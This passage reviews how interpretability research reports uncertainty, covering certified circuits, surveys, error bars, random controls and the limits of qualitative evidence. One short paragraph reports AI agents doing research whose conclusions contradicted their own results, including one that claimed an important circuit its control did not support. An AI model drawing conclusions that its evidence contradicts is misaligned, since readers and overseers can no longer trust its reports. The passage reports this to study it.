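Forcing scores into the range from 0 to 1 can also change the estimand. Suppose an edit scores 1 on half the inputs, where it fully restores the normal behaviour, and −1 on the other half, where it does equal harm. Its average score is 0, but changing the negative scores to 0 raises the average to 0.5.

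Asiaee notes that the method cannot show whether the score captures the mechanism of interest. The method also requires independent draws, so 1,000 tests that reuse 49 weekday questions provide much less evidence about other questions than the formula suggests. The tests should not include the inputs the researcher used to find the direction.

### Guarantees against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, provide a different kind of guarantee: that a small number of changes to the dataset could not reverse a finding. Their method has four steps:

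1. Delete each example with a probability of 0.6.
2. Search for the circuit using the remaining examples, and record which components it includes.
3. Repeat 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Accept a component if the results show, with 99.9% confidence, that its probability of inclusion is above 0.95. Reject it if its probability of exclusion is above 0.95, and otherwise make no decision.

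Adding one example to the dataset can change a component's inclusion probability by at most 0.4, because 60% of the random subsets would leave the new example out. A probability of 0.95 therefore stays at or above 0.55. In general, with a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, the guarantee covers

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, removals or replacements, rounded down. The default settings give 1.17, so they cover only one change. With p = 0.99 the guarantee covers 59, but each search then uses about 1% of the data.

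The theorem's claim that the decision will not change is slightly too strong. The majority result is guaranteed to stay the same, but the inclusion probability can still fall below the 0.95 needed for a decision. Suppose the search includes a component unless one particular example is present. If the dataset lacks that example, the component's inclusion probability is 1. Adding the example lowers it to 0.6, so most searches still include the component, but the full method no longer reaches a decision.

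On ImageNet, the certified circuits kept 34% of a network's components and classified 95% of images correctly, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and classified 83% correctly. But the test for each class used only images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. The reduction in size is more convincing for GPT-2, where certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

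The same method could certify yes-or-no geometric findings, such as whether the months appear in calendar order or whether a cosine lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The researcher would repeat the whole analysis on random subsets of the inputs and count how often the answer was yes. The guarantee would cover a few changes to the list of inputs, but not a new template or another training run.

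## How published studies report uncertainty

No one appears to have published a count of how many interpretability papers report intervals, vary seeds or replicate earlier findings. Two 2026 surveys come closest, but they mostly counted other things.

### The nearest counts

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers that use causal terms such as "circuit" or "mediator" state the assumptions under which their evidence would support a causal claim. They deliberately chose ten papers from several lines of research, and one coder assessed them. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have proved the claim wrong, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces a model's output, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that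 connect the two.

If the ten papers were a random sample, finding no such section in any of them would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their sample cannot show how common any practice is.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as title and venue. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30. Lin and Liu describe this as a robust finding, but an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one. They counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a validation score as causal support, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed on this question for 77% of papers, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.43.

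The other survey is much larger. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainable-AI papers from three major machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model, and 11% claimed to define explainability formally. None of the questions covered error bars, seeds or replication. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 96% for the language model's accuracy.

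Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Eight had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Fifteen said one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. This suggests that reporting is weak partly because researchers lack agreed methods. However, most respondents had used methods that score the importance of each input, and only four had worked on mechanistic interpretability.

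Reviews of neighbouring fields have counted related reporting and evaluation practices. *NIPS* (2018), a review of 121 machine-learning papers, found that about 30% reported confidence intervals and 3% made a formal quantitative comparison between models. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020 and found that 33% evaluated their method with only anecdotal evidence, although this share was falling.

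*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined papers on benchmarks scored by a language model. A person who read 30 of them found that five (16.7%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 34%) had repeated the evaluation. An automated coder's answers differed from the person's on only one of the 30 papers. A similar automated count of seeds and intervals in interpretability papers therefore looks feasible, provided that people check a sample of the answers.

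### Twelve studies of geometry

The table below shows how twelve studies of representation geometry report uncertainty. Three are from 2024 (Engels and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Gurnee and Tegmark), three are from 2025 (Modell and colleagues, Robinson and colleagues, and van der Wal and colleagues), and six are from 2026 (Gangloff, Karkada and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues, *Invariant Atoms*, and *Language, Not Code Abstraction*).

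| Practice | Studies that report it | Minimum count out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval or standard error for a main geometric quantity | Gangloff | 1 |
| More than one dataset or set of concepts | Engels and colleagues; Park and colleagues; Gurnee and Tegmark; Modell and colleagues; van der Wal and colleagues; Karkada and colleagues; Cho and colleagues | 7 |
| More than one training seed | van der Wal and colleagues; *Language, Not Code Abstraction* | 2 |
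| More than one analysis seed | Cho and colleagues; *Invariant Atoms* | 2 |
| Null network or shuffled control | Park and colleagues; Gröger and colleagues; *Language, Not Code Abstraction* | 3 |
| Correction for multiple tests | Robinson and colleagues; Gröger and colleagues; Cho and colleagues (for some tests) | 3 |

Each count is a minimum, because a study missing from a row may still follow the practice in a supplementary experiment. The studies were also hand-picked, and some were designed to measure variation, so the counts do not show how common each practice is in the field.

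Using several datasets is the most common practice in the table, and it usually requires only new inputs. Varying the training seed takes far more computation because it requires training new networks. Van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 and analysed them together with five existing ones. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, says that most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint, but it gives no count.

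Papers usually report some scores without an interval, even though one would be easy to compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps after which a network behaves as a proposed explanation predicts. This score depends on a finite sample of swaps and often on a random search, but papers typically report it as a single number.

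### What an error bar covers

Cho and colleagues' study of how language models represent correct and incorrect answers shows how much an error bar depends on what varied. They repeated their classification experiments with three seeds, which controlled how they split the questions into training and test sets and how the models generated answers for one baseline. The language models stayed the same, so these were analysis seeds.

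For GPT-2 Medium, the AUC on the main dataset was 0.750, with a standard deviation of 0.00005 across seeds. In a similar analysis of the same model and dataset, the standard deviation across the five test folds was 0.014, 280 times as large. This is probably because each seed's AUC is an average over all five folds, which together contain every question, so dividing the questions differently hardly changes it. Each fold contains only a fifth of the questions, so its result varies more.

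The standard error for new questions is roughly 0.014/√5, or about 0.006, which matches neither figure. A reader who took 0.00005 as the uncertainty would understate it by a factor of more than a hundred.

The same issue affects the significance tests. Cho and colleagues compared their probes with an entropy baseline using t-tests across the three seeds, with a Bonferroni correction. With such a test, a tiny difference can be significant if the seeds barely change the result. A significant result shows that the difference does not depend on the split, but provides little evidence that it would hold on new questions. The conclusion is safe here anyway, because the probes' AUCs were at least 0.80 and entropy's was about 0.51.

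Cho and colleagues report no interval for the study's main geometric quantity, the number of dimensions at which accuracy peaks. For Qwen2-7B, accuracy peaked at five dimensions in the main analysis and at twelve in a second analysis of the same dataset. In the second analysis, the AUC was 0.929 with twelve dimensions and 0.924 with eight, a difference they note is within the noise. For Qwen2.5-14B, the AUC was 0.951 with two, three or four dimensions.

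A researcher could resample the questions, repeat the analysis and record where the peak falls each time. All copies of a question would have to go into either the training set or the test set, so that the probe is never tested on a question it was trained on. If the peak ranged from, say, 3 to 12 dimensions, the result would support a claim that the useful subspace is small compared with the width of the layer, but not a claim about its exact dimension.

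Cho and colleagues ran their steering experiments with a single seed and relied on a large sample of 617 held-out questions. Steering Qwen2-7B from one extreme to the other along the learned direction changed its error rate by 9.1 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval would be 3.6 to 14.6 points. The real interval is probably narrower because both sets are answers to the same questions.

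The large sample does not show how much the result depends on the choice of control direction. For each of six models, Cho and colleagues compare the learned direction with a random direction and with a version of that random direction at right angles to the learned one. In Gemma 2 2B, the learned direction changed the error rate by 2.8 points in the expected direction, while the random control changed it by 3.1 points and the right-angled control by 4.5 points in the opposite direction. They subtract the right-angled control's effect from the learned direction's effect to get 7.3 points, more than half of which comes from the control. The learned direction did better than this control in all six models, so the overall pattern is fairly convincing, but the Gemma result alone is not. Testing twenty or more random directions per model would show how large an effect to expect by chance.

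The study also keeps each question's answers together when splitting the data, and it tests the probe on reworded answers to unseen questions. For two models, it checks whether choosing the number of dimensions inflated the results. It does not include a network with random weights or a test with shuffled labels.

### How much one random control can mislead

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measures how unreliable a single random control can be. The study looked for attention heads that carry out induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. As a control, it disabled random sets of heads from the same layers and measured the model's score on an induction task. The main results used one random set per condition, but the study later drew eight more sets for each of three models.

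| Model | No heads disabled | Original random set | Average of eight new sets | Range of new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

In the original control for Pythia 1B, disabling random heads raised the score ninefold, but the new sets suggest that the change is usually much smaller. The original draw was not very unusual. Each of nine random sets has a 1 in 9 chance of giving the highest score, so the chance that the original set does so in at least one of three models is about 30%.

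*Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends at least five seeds when an effect is large or has an unexpected sign. Using several seeds from the start would be better, because a misleading control can also produce an unremarkable result that nobody thinks to check.

### Error bars that are hard to interpret

Some papers report a "±" value that readers could interpret in several ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tabulates how closely steering vectors converge for seven kinds of prompt. Prompts with an added instruction score between 0.98 and 0.99, with almost no spread. Prompts that contain the start of an answer score between 0.84 and 0.91, and one of them scores 0.84 ± 0.18.

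If the scores are cosine similarities, as in the paper's other convergence results, they cannot exceed 1. An interval from 0.66 to 1.02 would include impossible values, so the 0.18 is more likely to be a standard deviation across datasets or repetitions. With 25 independent results, a standard deviation of 0.18 would give a standard error of 0.036.

Some conferences use a checklist to ask authors whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, what varied, and how they calculated it. They also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values.

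Answers to the checklist vary widely in detail. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals and results across seeds, and points to appendices that explain the calculations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. The answer in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) states that all error bars are much smaller than the effects and that all effects are statistically significant, but it does not give the source of variation or the size of any error bar. The number of papers that answer "yes" would therefore be a poor measure of how well they report uncertainty. It would be better to record which factors each paper varied and how many times.

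A detailed list of seeds can reveal gaps that a summary would hide. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists the seed for every experiment, most of which used one train-test split. The study repeated one experiment with three new splits, but each split's seed also set the probe's starting weights, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The original run of that experiment did not fix the probe's starting weights at all. Many papers with the same gap may not mention it.

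The code that produces intervals can also contain errors. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, describes two faults in its own software that changed published numbers. In one, all the bootstrap calculations drew from the same stream of random numbers, so adding an unrelated calculation earlier in the program changed later intervals. Giving each calculation its own stream prevents this, and using enough resamples makes the interval hardly depend on the random numbers.

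The same study included several versions of an analysis, all written from published descriptions, and found that the descriptions left room for different choices. Brain imaging had a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a well-known project in which research groups reached different results from the same data and question. An error bar from one group's analysis would not have covered the variation between groups.

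### Replication and research by AI agents

Replications would test many of these choices together, but journals and conferences offer few places to publish them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) opens with two studies that proposed competing explanations for the same mechanism in a neural network. It calls for a shared platform where researchers can add reproductions, negative results and partial results to existing papers. Such a platform would also make it easier to count how many findings replicate, which nobody can do reliably from the published papers alone.

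AI agents that carry out interpretability studies make some of the same reporting mistakes. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an automated evaluator to rerun and check such studies. When a study's conclusions did not match its results, the most common problem was missing statistical significance. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66, and the evaluator's replication gave 0.72. Without an interval, a reader can't tell whether this difference is surprising.

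Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit, although disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts of the model. The agent had run a suitable control, but its conclusion contradicted the result. A checklist that covered only whether the study included a random control would not have caught this error.

### Striking structure as evidence

Some researchers argue that interpretability currently needs qualitative observation more than formal statistics. An essay on qualitative research from the AI company Anthropic treats striking structure as evidence in itself. This is reasonable when a pattern is too specific to have arisen by chance. If the twelve months appear in calendar order around a circle, for example, a p-value would add very little. A plot can also show differences that a standard statistic doesn't capture. A circle and a filled disc both have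 a participation ratio of 2, but they look clearly different when plotted.

However, while striking structure is strong evidence against chance, it is much weaker evidence about the cause. Random walks produce smooth arcs in principal component plots, nonsense categories form neat simplices, and sparse autoencoders find features with simple descriptions in random networks. These patterns would appear again in a new sample, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned them or that they serve a purpose. The circle of months is a harder case because the network did learn it, but word co-occurrence may be enough to explain it.

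Qualitative researchers can check a plot without formal statistics by making the same plot for a random walk, a random network or word vectors and showing it beside the original. If readers cannot tell the two apart, the original does not support the more interesting explanation.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) directly tests descriptive evidence by comparing proposed mappings between two networks' representations with null mappings, made, for example, by adding a random rotation to a genuine mapping. CKA did not change under the null mappings, because it depends on the two sets of representations and not on the mapping between them. But the R² for predicting one network's activations from the other's fell to about −0.96, close to the −1 expected from predictions that vary as much as the true activations but are unrelated to them.

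Across four combinations of model and layer, a descriptive criterion accepted 12 of 20 null mappings, even on data held out from the original analysis. A test based on interventions rejected all 20 and accepted the genuine mapping in all four cases. If the 20 null mappings were independent, the intervention test's true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 14%. That is well below the 60% observed for the descriptive criterion, but the comparison covers only the kinds of null mapping the study tried.

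### When exploratory work should be exempt

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that its framework does not apply to exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and that its mathematical notation is optional. But it says papers that make claims should state their uncertainty, the null hypotheses they tested and the scope of their conclusions. This division is sensible because requiring a full set of seeds and controls before publishing an interesting plot would slow the search for hypotheses.

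Papers often explore data and draw conclusions in the same study, which makes their uncertainty harder to judge. Modell and colleagues looked at plots of colours, years and dates before proposing which shapes the representations follow, and they openly call these proposals conjectures. They then calculated the rank correlation for years from the same points they had plotted. It describes those points well, and the order of the years is too clear to be an accident. The logarithmic scale, which they adopted after the calendar scale failed, is a hypothesis that more clearly needs new data.

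Engels and colleagues also found their circles by eye, but they then tested phrases for times between the days of the week and edited the activations. These experiments could have contradicted their interpretation. The exemption for exploratory work applies to the first part of their study. Their claim that some models use the circle to calculate with weekdays depends on the later experiments.

Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss a broader defence of informal work, that deep learning also advanced through trial and error before theory caught up. They reply that deep learning researchers could see whether a new method predicted better, whereas explainability has no comparable measure of progress. Their reply applies well to geometry, where a mistaken account of a loop can remain plausible for years if nobody compares it with a suitable null.

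Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors may fill in required sections without thinking. The uninformative checklist answers suggest that this already happens. A requirement to report one specific comparison is harder to satisfy with standard wording than a general question about statistical significance.

Researchers can often explore and test their conclusions on data they already have by splitting it. For example, with 300 texts that mention months, a researcher can use 150 to choose the layer, the principal components and the shape to test, then apply those choices once to the other 150. This prevents the search from inflating the result and needs no extra computation. It does not rule out an explanation such as word co-occurrence, which would affect both halves equally.
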